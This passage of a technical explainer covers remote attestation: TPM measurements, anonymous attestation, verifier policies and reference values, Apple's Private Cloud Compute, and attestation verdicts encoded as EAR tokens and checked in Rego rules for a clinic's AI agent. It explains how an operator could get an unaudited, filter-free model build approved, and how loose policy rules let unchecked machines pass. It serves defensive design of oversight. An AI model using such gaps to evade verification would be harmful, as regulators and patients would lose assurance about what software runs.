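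Three of the changes alone can give one PC six legitimate values for register 7, where the company may have recorded one. These changes are a new KEK (the key that authorises updates to the lists), a new certificate on the allow list, and a Windows bootloader signed with that certificate. The new bootloader can't start until the allow list includes its certificate, so the list and bootloader can both be old, both be new, or the list can be new and the bootloader old. Each of these combinations can occur with or without the new KEK, which makes six. Other PC models have other manufacturers' keys and therefore other values.

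A company that insists on the old register value would lock out customers who followed Microsoft's advice. If it accepts any new value, it would also admit a PC on which an attacker had added a certificate, since that changes the same register. The company can avoid both problems by comparing the certificates in the event log with those Microsoft published. It could accept both generations of certificates for a while and later require the new one.

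The best-documented problem involves BitLocker, the Windows disk encryption, which can tie a disk's key to register 7. On a question page hosted by Microsoft (2026), a participant said that certificate expiry alone would neither stop a PC from starting nor trigger BitLocker's recovery procedure. But the security company Eclypsium warns that a PC can lose its new certificates, for instance when a repair shop replaces the motherboard or a firmware update restores the defaults. BitLocker then requires the recovery key because the register no longer matches the expected value. A remote service that checked for the new value would find the same mismatch but have no recovery key to request.

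A company that relies on Google's verdicts doesn't have to track which versions of Android count as genuine, because Google does. But Google can change what a label means, so a phone can lose the label without any change to its software. When Google added the one-year update requirement to MEETS_STRONG_INTEGRITY in May 2025, it estimated that about 14.5% fewer responses would include that label.

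### Identifying a genuine device without tracking it

A TPM has a permanent key with a certificate from its manufacturer. If the TPM showed this key to every service, the services could compare records and track the PC. In an early solution, a certification authority checks the permanent key and issues a temporary one for use with services. The services see only the temporary key, but the authority can still link it to the PC.

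Since Android 15, every device has had to support short-lived attestation certificates, which a provisioning server issues and which differ from app to app. Apple gives developers a count of keys that doesn't reveal the device, but Apple has to recognise the device to produce the count. Android can also give system apps an identifier made from a hardware secret, the app's ID and a counter that advances every 30 days, so the identifier differs between apps and changes when the counter advances.

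Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, removes the need to trust the authority with this link. The TPM holds a secret number f. An issuer, typically the manufacturer, checks once that the TPM is genuine and signs f without learning it. When a service later requests an attestation, the TPM computes a pseudonym

P = Bᶠ

where B is a number derived from a name that the TPM and the service agree on. The calculation takes place in a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly recover f from P. The TPM and its PC then produce a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the service that the TPM knows the f behind P and has the issuer's signature on it, but reveals neither.

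A PC's pseudonym is Bᶠ, where f is a secret held in its TPM. If a service always uses the same B, it receives the same pseudonym from a PC each time and can ban a PC that has been used for abuse. Another service with a different B receives a different pseudonym and can't match the two, even with the issuer's help. If B is random each time, even a single service can't link two visits. If someone extracts f from a TPM and publishes it, every service can compute Bᶠ and reject that pseudonym.

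For the safety filter, the company would want a fixed B, because with a random B one broker could serve thousands of customers and appear as thousands of different PCs. The scheme hides only the key, so a PC with an unusual set of measurements in its log may be recognisable from the log alone.

### Owners who change their own software

Many people object that attestation lets companies refuse service to owners who have changed their own devices. A phone whose owner has replaced the original Android with an independent version can't get the MEETS_DEVICE_INTEGRITY label, even if that version is fully patched, while a certified phone last patched three years ago can get it. The label therefore partly measures who controls the software rather than how secure the phone is.

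Android Authority notes that developers could once choose whether to enforce hardware-backed checks, which are much harder to bypass, but that these checks are now part of the baseline for every app that uses Play Integrity, which leaves phone owners with less freedom than before. Beebom's *Google's New Play Integrity Changes Could Lock Out Banking Apps* says that banking apps may also refuse phones that have gone more than a year without an update, a delay that is often the manufacturer's fault. On PCs, Maruccia, in *Windows Secure Boot certificates are expiring after more than 15 years*, says that online games increasingly require secure boot, which puts Linux users at a disadvantage. Readers of OSnews' *The original Secure Boot certificates are about to expire* complained that the design puts Microsoft in control, though one added that most motherboards let owners install their own keys.

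Companies that rely on attestation reply that the person holding the device is sometimes the attacker. Apple's examples include a student who modifies an exam app to submit false answers and a player who adds a cheat menu to a game. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* adds fraud and unauthorised access. In these cases the service can't rely on what the owner says, and the same is true when a customer wants to remove a safety filter. Google stresses that its API blocks nobody and that developers decide how to respond. It suggests that they ask for extra verification on less trusted devices, and Apple advises limiting access and monitoring more closely before blocking outright.

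That reply justifies checking the device, but not accepting only manufacturers' software. Key Attestation already allows a more precise rule. For a yellow phone, it reports a hash of the key the owner chose, so a company could approve an independent version of Android by checking for its publisher's key. The company would have to review these versions and maintain a list of approved keys, and many companies will probably find it easier to use Google's label.

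The company with the safety filter could also run a second filter on its own server for the features it supplies, such as web search. It would then depend less on the state of the customer's device and could turn fewer people away. Neither approach affects a customer who downloads an openly available model and runs it offline, because that customer needs nothing from the company's server.

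## How a verifier decides whether the measurements are right

In the key service example, the verifier checked the report's signature, random number and measurements. RFC 9334 calls this appraisal of evidence. In practice, a verifier also has to check for revoked keys and old firmware and work through the event log. A failure means something different at each step.

### From signature to reference value

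The verifier starts with the signature because an unsigned report could contain anything. It already holds the manufacturer's root certificate. The root key signs an intermediate certificate, the intermediate key signs the certificate for the chip's key, and the chip's key signs the report. If any of these signatures fails, the verifier can't confirm where the report came from, so it can't conclude anything about the software. A check may fail because someone altered the report, or because the server has a new type of processor whose certificates the verifier lacks. A software imitation of a TPM, like the one in Sokolov's experiment, also fails because no manufacturer has certified its key, even though its signatures are mathematically correct.

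The verifier then checks whether the manufacturer has revoked the key. If it has, the verifier must discard the whole report, because anyone who holds a leaked key can sign any report. A report that shows outdated firmware is harder to judge. It may be genuine, but a known flaw in that firmware could have let an attacker falsify the measurements. The Trusted Computing Group recommends using attestation to recover from this kind of flaw. The operator installs the fix, restarts the server and submits new evidence. On AMD processors, the update also replaces the VCEK signing key, so a key stolen through the old firmware can't sign reports for the new version.

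If the random number in the report is not the one the verifier issued, the operator may be replaying an old report, or the server may have mixed up two requests. The verifier can ask again with a new number, and repeated failures are harder to explain as an accident.

Next, the verifier repeats the register calculation over the event log. If the result differs from the signed registers, the registers are still genuine, but an attacker may have deleted an entry from the log. The mismatch can also be harmless. If the server records a program after copying the log but before requesting the quote, the register includes one more measurement than the log. The verifier should request a new log and quote, because without a matching log it usually can't tell which components ran.

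Finally, the verifier compares each digest with the reference values and checks settings that the digests don't cover, such as AMD's debugging permission. A mismatch here is the most informative failure, because genuine hardware has reported software that nobody approved. Sokolov describes it as evidence of a discrepancy rather than an absence of evidence. The software may be malicious, or it may be a legitimate update that reached the server before its reference value reached the verifier.

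Harmless failures can easily outnumber attacks. Suppose an operator has 10,000 servers, someone has tampered with one, and 1% of the others fail verification because of bugs or late reference values. About 101 servers fail, only one of them because of an attack. If the rate of false failures falls to 0.01%, about two servers fail, including the one that was tampered with. The Trusted Computing Group wants nearly all failures to reflect real problems, because otherwise an operator could not defend scrapping the machines that fail.

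### Who writes the two policies

RFC 9334 calls the verifier owner's rules the appraisal policy for evidence and the relying party owner's rules the appraisal policy for attestation results. For the operator's server, the evidence policy might accept any of six kernels and mark firmware as outdated if it is more than one release behind. The key service's policy might then allow a server with outdated firmware to run a public demonstration model but not to receive the key to the audited one.

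The verifier's owner has to follow firmware releases and newly discovered flaws, while the relying party's owner has to know the consequences of a wrong decision. Separating the two roles reduces the relying party's work, because it needs to trust only the verifier's key, and the verifier can translate each manufacturer's measurements into common terms.

One party may write both policies. This is often harmless, as when a bank checks its own laptops, because the bank bears the loss if its rules are too loose. The arrangement fails when the operator being examined writes the policies. Suppose the operator builds a version of the model program without the safety filter, adds that version's digest to the reference values, and then deploys it. The hardware is genuine, the report is fresh, the log matches and the digest is on the list, so the regulator receives a correctly signed approval of a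 program that the auditor has never seen.

Even an honest operator can cause problems by writing both the evidence policy and the relying party's policy. If an update makes half the servers fail overnight, the quickest fix is to loosen the evidence policy until they pass. The verifier then reports outdated firmware as good, and someone reading the verdicts later can't see that the standard changed. If different people write the two policies, the verifier continues to report the firmware as outdated, and the relying party's owner has to grant an exception, which an auditor can find and question.

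An attacker who can change a policy doesn't need to defeat the hardware, so RFC 9334 requires secure delivery of policies as well as evidence. A relying party may even require its owner's system to pass attestation before accepting a new policy from it. Publishing the policy is a simpler safeguard. Bicakci's *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) cites Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure, whose publicly verifiable policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives).

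### Where reference values come from

Manufacturers usually supply the expected values for their own hardware and firmware, as NVIDIA does in its manifest for GPUs. But a server contains components from several companies. Intel knows the right measurement of its TDX module, a Linux distributor knows the right measurements of its kernels, and the model program's developer or auditor has to supply its digest.

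*Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format, CoRIM, in which each supplier can describe its own component. The verifier's policy determines whose statements the verifier accepts about each component. A CoRIM file can give an exact digest, a range or a minimum security version. It can also describe an undesired state, so it could list the hashes of the vulnerable shims. Endorsements use the same format, so a test laboratory could use it to state that a firmware version has passed certification, which the device can't measure about itself.

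CoRIM is not yet a finished standard. Draft 12, dated 1 November 2026, is still in the working group's last call, which began in October 2025. Michael Richardson, who shepherds the document through the IETF, wrote in August 2025 in the history of *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* that the format was needed and well designed. He also called it complex, noted that almost all its implementers were also its authors, and thought another implementation would help. Early adopters will probably face changes to the format and find few independent tools.

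A manifest identifies who vouches for a digest, but an outsider can't tell from it what the software does. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. If a state compelled a cloud provider to deploy a compromised build, the provider could list that build's digest in the manifest like any other.

Reproducible builds let outsiders connect a digest to source code. The developer publishes the source and the exact build tools, and removes anything that varies between runs, such as timestamps. Anyone who compiles the source then gets the same file, bit for bit. An auditor who has read the source can calculate the reference value without relying on the operator, though the auditor may have missed a flaw.

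Public logs make it harder to use a build in secret. The developer enters each release's digest in a list that anyone can read and that nobody can alter unnoticed. Such logs usually hash every entry, then hash the results in pairs until a single hash remains. Changing any entry changes that final hash. To prove that an entry is among 2²⁰ (about a million), whoever runs the log has to send only 20 other hashes. Readers also have to compare the final hashes they receive, since someone running a log dishonestly could show different lists to different people. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software, but it prevents an operator from secretly deploying a malicious build.

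### How the list of acceptable values grows

Suppose the operator's virtual machines may use any of four firmware versions, six kernels and five GPU drivers. This gives

4 × 6 × 5 = 120

combinations. If one digest covers the whole launch image, as on AMD processors, the verifier needs all 120 values. AMD's digest also covers the initial state of each virtual processor, so three sizes of virtual machine raise the total to 360. Each new kernel then adds another 4 × 5 × 3 = 60.

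With an event log, which lists each component separately, the verifier needs only 4 + 6 + 5 = 15 digests, and a new kernel adds one. But this list allows every combination, including ones that nobody has tested. If the newest driver is safe only with the two newest kernels, the verifier needs an extra rule to enforce that. RFC 9334 provides for rules that check one claim against another, as well as for exact matches, ranges and sets.

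The verifier's owner can also replace digests with a required signer and a minimum security version. The developer raises a program's security version when fixing a security flaw. Suppose the six kernels have security versions 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5. A rule that requires the distributor's signature and a security version of at least 4 accepts the last three. It will also accept the next release without anyone changing the policy.

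| Event | Exact digest | Signer and minimum version |
|---|---|---|
| Routine update | Fails until the owner adds the new digest | Passes |
| Newly discovered flaw | The owner removes the old digests | The developer raises the version and the owner raises the minimum |
| Malicious build with a valid signature | Fails unless someone put it on the list | Passes if its version number is high enough |

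The old copies of shim would pass a rule that checked only for Microsoft's signature. Requiring a minimum version would exclude them, provided the verifier read the version from signed data rather than from the unprotected descriptions in the event log.

Checking the signer and a minimum version is often sensible for firmware and drivers from established manufacturers, because the relying party has to trust those manufacturers anyway and outages occur when digest lists are updated late. For the model program, the regulator should require the exact digest of the version that the auditor examined. If the operator signs the program, a rule that accepts version 4 or later also accepts a version 5 without the safety filter.

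### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, uses public reference values on a large scale. It runs AI models for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or other Apple device. The servers have to decrypt a request to answer it, so the device checks a server's software before sending the request.

According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the original servers, or nodes, use Apple processors and a reduced operating system based on iOS. They have no remote shell, interactive debugger or general-purpose logging. A node runs only code on a list that Apple has signed, and nothing can add to this list while the node is running. The attested measurements therefore cover all the code the node can load, including programs that start after launch.

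Apple records the measurements of each release in an append-only public log. When a user makes a request, a load balancer offers the phone a small group of nodes. The phone checks each node's certificate and looks for its measurements in the log. It then encrypts the request so that only the nodes that pass can read it. The phone acts as both verifier and relying party, since it checks the nodes and withholds the data from any that fail.

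Someone might still tamper with a node's hardware so that it passes verification when it shouldn't. Apple limits the damage by hiding users' identities from the load balancer, and a relay run by another company hides their network addresses. An attacker who controls one node therefore can't direct a chosen person's requests to it.

Outsiders can inspect the compiled software of every production release of Private Cloud Compute, including unencrypted copies of the bootloader and the Secure Enclave's operating system. With the tools described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, they can check the log's consistency and start a slightly modified release in a virtual machine. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports that Apple also released source code for some components, including the code that validates attestations. Apple offers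 rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws.

Researchers can't rebuild a whole release, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. Apple may also publish the software up to 90 days after logging a release, so a harmful release could process requests before any outsider examines it. Apple's publication promise covers the operating system, applications and executables, but does not mention the model's weights.

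Outsiders also can't examine the chips in the data centres. Apple images the components before sealing each server, and a third-party observer monitors the checks done before a node receives its certificate. Ernst & Young (2026) found Apple's controls over this process effective for the year to April 2026, but gave no opinion on the integrity of the AI services.

In the original system, Apple designs the chips, certifies and runs the nodes, supplies the reference values and writes the phone software that checks them. A verdict from such a system would normally be weak evidence about Apple itself. The log strengthens that evidence because Apple can't easily give some customers a different build in secret. Apple would have to list the build publicly or change the phones' software to skip the check, and researchers could discover either. But Apple could still certify a false node whose key it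 held outside any secure chip. Such a node could report any measurements listed in the log, so customers have to rely on the observer and the auditor to prevent this.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which spreads these roles among more companies. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan chip, which Google Cloud (2026) calls a hardware root of trust. For any component that could leak user data, the software attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A log of software would not reveal a substituted machine, so Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of the hardware. Google runs the machines, but Apple devices accept only software Apple has approved. Google Cloud says the host software is open source. Apple planned to phase in the full protections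 over the summer, and InfoQ (2026) reported in July that the regions and capacity had not been disclosed.

When Google first released its Private AI Compute service, it relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and left further independent verification for later. Customers could learn that the design had passed the review, but they could not check whether a particular server was running the reviewed software.

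Apple's scheme suggests that reference values are more useful when outsiders can identify the software they represent. This is easier for Apple than for most operators, because Apple controls the software and can limit the number of releases. An operator with 120 combinations would have far more to publish. Publication also carries a risk: RFC 9334 warns that attackers can learn about a system's defences from its reference values and policies.

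A regulator could ask for less than Apple provides. The operator could log each program's digest publicly before using it and show the code only to an auditor. Outsiders would know that a new version existed and could ask whether the auditor had approved it. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes several levels of transparency, including accountability for the reviewers themselves. In its user study, greater transparency made participants more comfortable, but some misunderstood what it meant, so users' confidence is a poor test of whether a scheme works.

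### Who runs the verifier

| Who runs the verifier | Main advantage | What the relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Knows its own firmware and revoked keys | One company for the device keys, the reference values and the verdict |
| Cloud provider | Knows which machines and software it deployed | The company whose machines are under examination |
| Relying party | Needs no outside verdict | Its own skill, and the suppliers' certificates and reference values |
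| Independent body | Has no direct stake in the result | That body's competence and security, and the suppliers |

NVIDIA's attestation service checks GPU reports together with evidence from the AMD or Intel processor. Anyone who relies on the GPU already has to trust NVIDIA, which installs the signing key and could in principle certify a false key. Using NVIDIA's verifier therefore requires less additional trust than it might seem. A mistake in NVIDIA's manifest is a greater concern, because it may go unnoticed if nobody else repeats the check.

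A cloud provider can check things that a chip maker can't, such as whether a machine is in the expected data centre. Customers see little of how these checks are done. The Trusted Computing Group notes that collusion is less likely when the hardware vendor is separate from the cloud provider, but cloud providers increasingly make their own chips.

Some cloud customers can use a verifier run by a company other than their cloud provider. In April 2025, Intel introduced one as a private preview for TDX machines on Google Cloud, though Intel also makes the chips in those machines. It has also previewed support for AMD machines on Microsoft's Azure, where it is neither the chip maker nor the cloud provider. InfoQ reports that the certificate company DigiCert provides third-party attestation in addition to Google's own verification.

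A relying party or independent body can use Veraison, an open-source verifier developed under the Confidential Computing Consortium, part of the Linux Foundation. Veraison takes in evidence, endorsements and reference values, and is one of the few implementations of CoRIM. Anyone can inspect its code, but people who rely on its verdict also have to trust whoever runs it and whoever supplies its reference values. If the operator both runs Veraison and supplies the reference values, the verdict isn't independent, even though the code is open source.

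Keylime, another open-source system, repeatedly collects TPM quotes and compares them with reference values, as Sokolov notes, whereas NVIDIA's check typically happens once at start-up. Repeated checks can catch a program that starts later, provided that Linux's file measurement records it. The user has to trust the TPM's manufacturer, the kernel that records the files, and whoever runs Keylime and maintains the list of approved values. A company can use Keylime to find out whether an intruder has changed its servers, but if the company runs it for a regulator, the regulator still has to trust the company.

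The relying party can also ask the verifier to attest itself, as RFC 9334 describes. A regulator could confirm that an independent body runs an unmodified copy of Veraison in a confidential virtual machine, then accept its verdicts on thousands of servers. The regulator would have to do its own appraisal of that virtual machine, and the appraisal would not reveal errors in the reference values.

For the operator's claim about the audited model, the manufacturers could supply the values for firmware and drivers, and the auditor could supply the digest of the model program. The regulator, or a body it appoints, would run the verifier. The operator could still propose new versions but not approve them.

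## Turning attestation verdicts into input for policy rules

Suppose a clinic uses an AI agent to draft letters to patients. The agent runs on a rented server with an Intel TDX virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU. For each letter, it requests one patient's file from the clinic's records system. A policy engine in that system receives named values, such as the action "read_record", the patient's number and the doctor's name, and returns allow or deny. The clinic now wants to add the condition that an independent verifier has approved the state of the server.

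The server's evidence can't go straight into such a rule. Intel's quote and NVIDIA's report are binary structures with different layouts, while a policy engine works on named attributes. Even with a parser for each, the clinic would still have to interpret hashes that differ between Intel and AMD and change with firmware updates.

A server often attests only once, when it starts, but the policy engine decides on every request. If an agent requests one file a minute for eight hours, a single startup verdict has to support 480 decisions. The rule therefore has to check when the verifier issued the verdict and how long it remains usable.

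One request also depends on several chips. The clinic wants one answer for the whole server, but if the answer is no, it needs to know whether the processor or the GPU caused the refusal.

Missing information is harder to handle because a policy engine returns yes or no, but a verifier may be unable to reach a verdict. For instance, it may have reference values for Intel's firmware but none for the clinic's model program. A rule that treats a missing verdict as a failure may turn away sound servers, while one that treats it as a pass lets in software that nobody has checked.

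### Tokens with named claims

*The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025) defines the format of an EAT, a signed set of claims that each have a name and a value. Its simplest example contains a random number, a serial number, a manufacturer's number, the software name "Acme IoT OS" and its version, "3.1.4". The token can be encoded in CBOR, a compact binary format, or JSON, a text format. In JSON it is a JSON Web Token (JWT), which many websites already use for logins, so common policy engines can read it. A token can also contain other tokens or sets of claims, one for each part of a composite machine.

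The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) became a proposed standard, RFC 9711, in April 2025. It is a framework for defining tokens, so it makes no claim mandatory. Recipients should ignore claims they don't recognise. Two valid tokens may therefore have no claims in common. People who want to exchange tokens have to agree on a profile, which lists the required claims and the permitted signature algorithms.

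Attesters can use the RFC 9711 token format for evidence, and verifiers can use it for results. A verifier may reduce a set of measurements to a pass or fail, or it may forward a claim unchanged. RFC 9711 sets no rules for this, so each relying party has to find out what its verifier does. If a relying party receives the software version "3.1.4" in a result, the verifier may have checked it against a list of approved versions or only copied it from the evidence.

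### Eight categories and four tiers

*Attestation Results for Secure Interactions* (Voit, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), usually called AR4SI, proposes eight categories to give verdicts a common meaning.

| Category | What the verifier assesses |
|---|---|
| instance-identity | Whether it recognises this particular machine as uncompromised |
| configuration | Whether the settings expose known vulnerabilities |
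| executables | The programs, scripts and other files loaded into memory |
| file-system | The files in a chosen set of directories |
| hardware | Whether the hardware and firmware are genuine and free of known flaws |
| runtime-opaque | Whether other software on the machine can see into the attester's memory |
| storage-opaque | Whether the machine encrypts the secrets it stores |
| sourced-data | Whether the data the machine uses come from systems that passed attestation |

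The verifier gives each category it has assessed a whole number between −128 and 127. The number falls into one of four tiers:

| Tier | Positive values and zero | Negative values | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 1 | −1 | The verifier makes no assertion |
| Affirming | 2 to 31 | −2 to −32 | The verifier supports this aspect of the machine |
| Warning | 32 to 95 | −33 to −96 | The verifier has found a reason for caution |
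| Contraindicated | 96 to 127 | −97 to −128 | The verifier considers this aspect untrustworthy |

Apart from −1, which stands for a malfunction of the verifier, the negative values are for reasons that the standard does not define.

Voit and colleagues kept the list short so that verifiers wouldn't each support a different selection of similar claims, which relying parties would then have to reconcile. They also include a value only if it could change a relying party's decision. When several values apply to one category, the verifier reports one from the most serious tier. A GPU with genuine firmware and a known flaw therefore gets 32 for hardware rather than 2.

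For executables, the values 2 and 3 are both in the affirming tier, so a rule that checks only the tier can't distinguish them. A 2 means that the machine has loaded only approved programs, scripts and other files during and after start-up, while a 3 covers only the programs loaded during start-up. A verifier that has received only the start-up measurements can correctly report 3 even if the server has since loaded an altered model program, so the clinic should require 2.

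The clinic also shouldn't refuse every machine with a warning in any category. A server that takes its data from an ordinary database, which produces no attestation, gets a warning value of 32 for sourced-data if the verifier assesses that category. Voit and colleagues suggest that the relying party first discard the categories its policy doesn't use, then accept the machine if all mandatory categories are affirming and no disqualifying category is contraindicated.

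They also advise discarding claims that the hardware could not support, such as a verdict that a machine with only a TPM is runtime-opaque.

AR4SI standardises the terms of a verdict but not how strict the verifier must be, so the clinic still has to choose a verifier whose methods and reference values it accepts. Under the draft, verifiers are expected to publish what kinds of evaluation they carry out, but proof of a particular verdict is out of scope.

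### The EAT Attestation Result

*EAT Attestation Results* (Fossati, Voit et al., 2026) combines the token format and the categories in a single message, the EAT Attestation Result (EAR). The verifier signs the message, which includes the time of issue, the verifier software's developer and build, and a separate entry for each part of the machine. Each entry has an overall status, which is one of the four tiers, and normally the numbers for the individual categories. It can also identify the policies the verifier applied, so an auditor can later find out which standard the verifier used to reach its verdict.

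An entry can also carry two separate groups of claims, those copied from the evidence, such as a program's digest, and those the verifier added, such as a certification it looked up. The clinic can therefore at least see that the copied version number, "3.1.4", came from the machine. The EAR can also include the complete original evidence, which lets a second verifier or an auditor repeat the check. Under the draft, implementers should be able to leave this evidence out because it may identify the machine.

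For a composite machine, the EAR can list which part belongs under which. The clinic has to rely on the verifier for this list, so the verifier must have confirmed that the processor and GPU really work together. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA propose a profile for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, which is almost exactly the clinic's hardware. The IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026) is a proposal for the evidence itself, in which a lead attester signs one token with a digest of each device's evidence. Each device's evidence keeps its original format and signature.

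EAR and AR4SI are still drafts. The working group adopted EAR in April 2025, according to the document history in IETF's *EAT Attestation Results*. The August 2025 version of AR4SI by Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2025) expired in February 2026, and the next version did not appear until May. The group's document list, IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats)*, shows AR4SI at version 11, dated 30 October 2026, and EAR at version 06, dated 19 November. Neither has entered the working group's last call.

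The May 2026 drafts of EAR and AR4SI had obvious gaps. EAR's security section contained only the words "TODO Security", and AR4SI's had only placeholder text. EAR's first example listed a configuration warning in the explanation but not in the data. AR4SI's text permitted a verdict with no categories, but its formal definition required at least one. EAR listed three software packages from the Veraison project, one of alpha quality and two pre-alpha. A company that adopts EAR now should record which draft its verifier follows, because the field names have already changed once.

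### The clinic's rule

At 9:00 on 7 October 2026 the verifier checks the clinic's server. It finds nothing wrong with the processor or the virtual machine, but the GPU runs genuine firmware with a known flaw. Leaving out the signature and the fields that identify the format and the verifier, the EAR could look like this:

```json
{
  "iat": 1791363600,
  "exp": 1791367200,
  "ear_status": "warning",
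  "submods": {
    "cpu": {
      "ear_status": "affirming",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "hardware": 2,
        "executables": 2,
        "runtime-opaque": 2
      }
    },
    "gpu": {
      "ear_status": "warning",
      "ear_trustworthiness_vector": {
        "hardware": 32,
        "configuration": 2
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The field `iat` gives the time of issue in seconds since the start of 1970, and `exp` gives the expiry time, one hour later. The entry "cpu" covers the processor and the virtual machine it protects. A GPU configuration value of 2 means the settings are known and approved, and the clinic's verifier assigns this value only if the GPU's protection is switched on. The status at the top can be no better than the worst status below it, so the GPU's warning lowers the top status to "warning".

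Fossati and colleagues recommend Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, as a good match for EARs in JWT form. Its rule language, Rego, has built-in functions for checking and decoding these tokens. The clinic's rule could be:

```rego
package clinic.records

default allow := false

required := {
    "cpu": {"hardware", "executables", "runtime-opaque"},
    "gpu": {"hardware", "configuration"},
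}

allow if {
    input.action == "read_record"
    input.doctor == data.treating_doctor[input.patient]

    io.jwt.verify_es256(input.ear_token, json.marshal(data.trusted_verifiers))
    [_, ear, _] := io.jwt.decode(input.ear_token)
    time.now_ns() < ear.exp * 1000000000

    every part, categories in required {
        every category in categories {
            value := ear.submods[part].ear_trustworthiness_vector[category]
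            value >= 2
            value <= 31
        }
    }
    ear.submods.cpu.ear_trustworthiness_vector.executables == 2
}
```

In Rego, `allow` keeps its default value, false, unless every line between the outer braces succeeds. The first two lines are ordinary access control and would be there without attestation. The next three check the verifier's signature, decode the token and compare its expiry time with the current time. The nested block looks up each required category for the processor and the GPU and accepts only the standard affirming values. The last line requires the stricter value for executables. The records system also has to confirm that the EAR describes the server making the request, which the rule alone can't do.

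When the agent asks for a file at 9:10, the signature is valid, the token has fifty minutes left and the processor passes. The GPU's hardware value is 32, which is above 31, so OPA returns `allow: false` and the records system refuses the file. If the operator installs fixed firmware and submits new evidence, the verifier can issue an EAR with a hardware value of 2, and the same request then succeeds under the same rule.

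The clinic can still allow some actions in the meantime. Lundblade and colleagues mention partial trust, such as allowing a payment only up to a limit. A second rule could let the agent read appointment times while the GPU's hardware value is 32, as long as every other required value is affirming. The rule would need to check the individual values, because a flaw in the processor would produce the same overall status, "warning". Since 32 doesn't identify the specific flaw, the clinic should ask the verifier whether the flaw could expose patient data before writing an exception.

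### A numeric threshold that accepts almost anything

Warnings start at 32, so a programmer might replace the range check with `value < 32`. This version gives the right answer for the GPU in the example but fails on many other values:

| GPU hardware value | Meaning | Clinic's rule | `value < 32` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Genuine | Allow | Allow |
| 32 | Genuine, with known vulnerabilities | Refuse | Refuse |
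| 0 | No claim | Refuse | Allow |
| 1 | Evidence that the verifier couldn't evaluate | Refuse | Allow |
| −1 | Verifier malfunction | Refuse | Allow |
| −5 | Non-standard reason for affirming | Refuse | Allow |
| −40 | Non-standard warning | Refuse | Allow |
| −100 | Non-standard contraindication | Refuse | Allow |

A threshold that accepts every value below 32 accepts 160 of the 256 possible values. Only 61 of these are affirming (the thirty from 2 to 31 and the thirty-one from −32 to −2). The other 99 are the three values in the "none" tier, 64 warnings and 32 contraindications. The threshold therefore accepts a machine that the verifier has rated untrustworthy if the verifier used a non-standard reason.

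Removing the minus sign first doesn't quite work either, because the negative ranges are shifted by one. The value 32 is a warning but −32 is affirming, and 96 is a contraindication but −96 is a warning. The clinic's rule avoids this by rejecting all negative values. It therefore also excludes machines that the verifier affirmed for a non-standard reason, which is sensible unless the clinic has learned from the verifier what that reason means.

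The overall status carries the same risk in the binary encoding, CBOR. The tiers are words in JSON, but CBOR uses 0 for none, 2 for affirming, 32 for warning and 96 for contraindicated. A rule that accepts any value below 32 would also accept 0, which means the verifier makes no assertion about the machine.

### Categories that are missing from the verdict

AR4SI advises relying parties to treat a missing category like a 0. The clinic's rule does so because it starts from its own list of required categories. If the EAR has no hardware value for the GPU, the lookup is undefined, the line fails and the clinic refuses the request.

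Slightly different rules mishandle missing values. A rule that checks that each value in the EAR is affirming still passes if one is missing. A rule that denies access when `value >= 32` doesn't take effect if the value is missing, so a gateway that allows everything not denied lets the request through. In Rego, a rule that allows access when `not value >= 32` also lets it through, because `not` succeeds when the expression after it is undefined.

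An attestation verdict can give part of a machine the status "affirming" even when the verifier has not appraised everything in that part. The May draft of EAR includes an example of a two-part machine that uses Arm's confidential computing design, in which a confidential virtual machine is called a realm. The verdict has separate entries for the platform and the realm, both with the status "affirming". The platform has a value of 2 for identity, executables and hardware. The realm has a value of 2 for identity and no other values, so the verifier has not appraised the realm's programs.

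Fossati and colleagues explain that a platform's verifier may not know the reference values for the customer's workload, in which case the relying party usually has to complete the appraisal. The status is correct under the draft's definition because it depends on the worst category present, so a missing category does not lower it. But if the clinic's rule only required both entries to be "affirming", it would accept this machine. An operator could replace the model program with one that copies patient files to another server and still get the same two statuses.

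The clinic's rule requires a value of 2 for executables, so it would refuse the realm. To get that value, the clinic could give its verifier the reference value for the model program, or pass the original evidence to a second verifier that has it. A relying party may also ask the verifier to leave out the individual categories and send only the status. The draft recommends against this. With only the status, the clinic could not tell that the realm's value for executables was missing.

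Requiring every category can also make a rule refuse a good verdict. AR4SI lets a verifier leave out a claim that follows from the type of hardware, and the relying party should then treat the claim as present. TDX encrypts the memory of every virtual machine it protects, so a verifier could omit runtime-opaque from a good verdict, and the clinic's rule would refuse it. The simplest remedy is to have the verifier always state this category. Otherwise the rule has to read the type of hardware from the verdict and fill in the implied values.

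### A badly signed token with a good status

EAR's May draft includes its own Rego example. The rule checks the signature, decodes the token and returns an object with three fields:

```json
{
  "verified": true,
  "appraisal-status": true,
  "trustworthiness-vector": { "executables": 2, "hardware": 2, "instance-identity": 2 }
}
```

Unlike the clinic's rule, the example stores the result of the signature check in a variable with `:=`. In Rego, this assignment succeeds even when the result is false, so the rule continues and puts the result in the field "verified".

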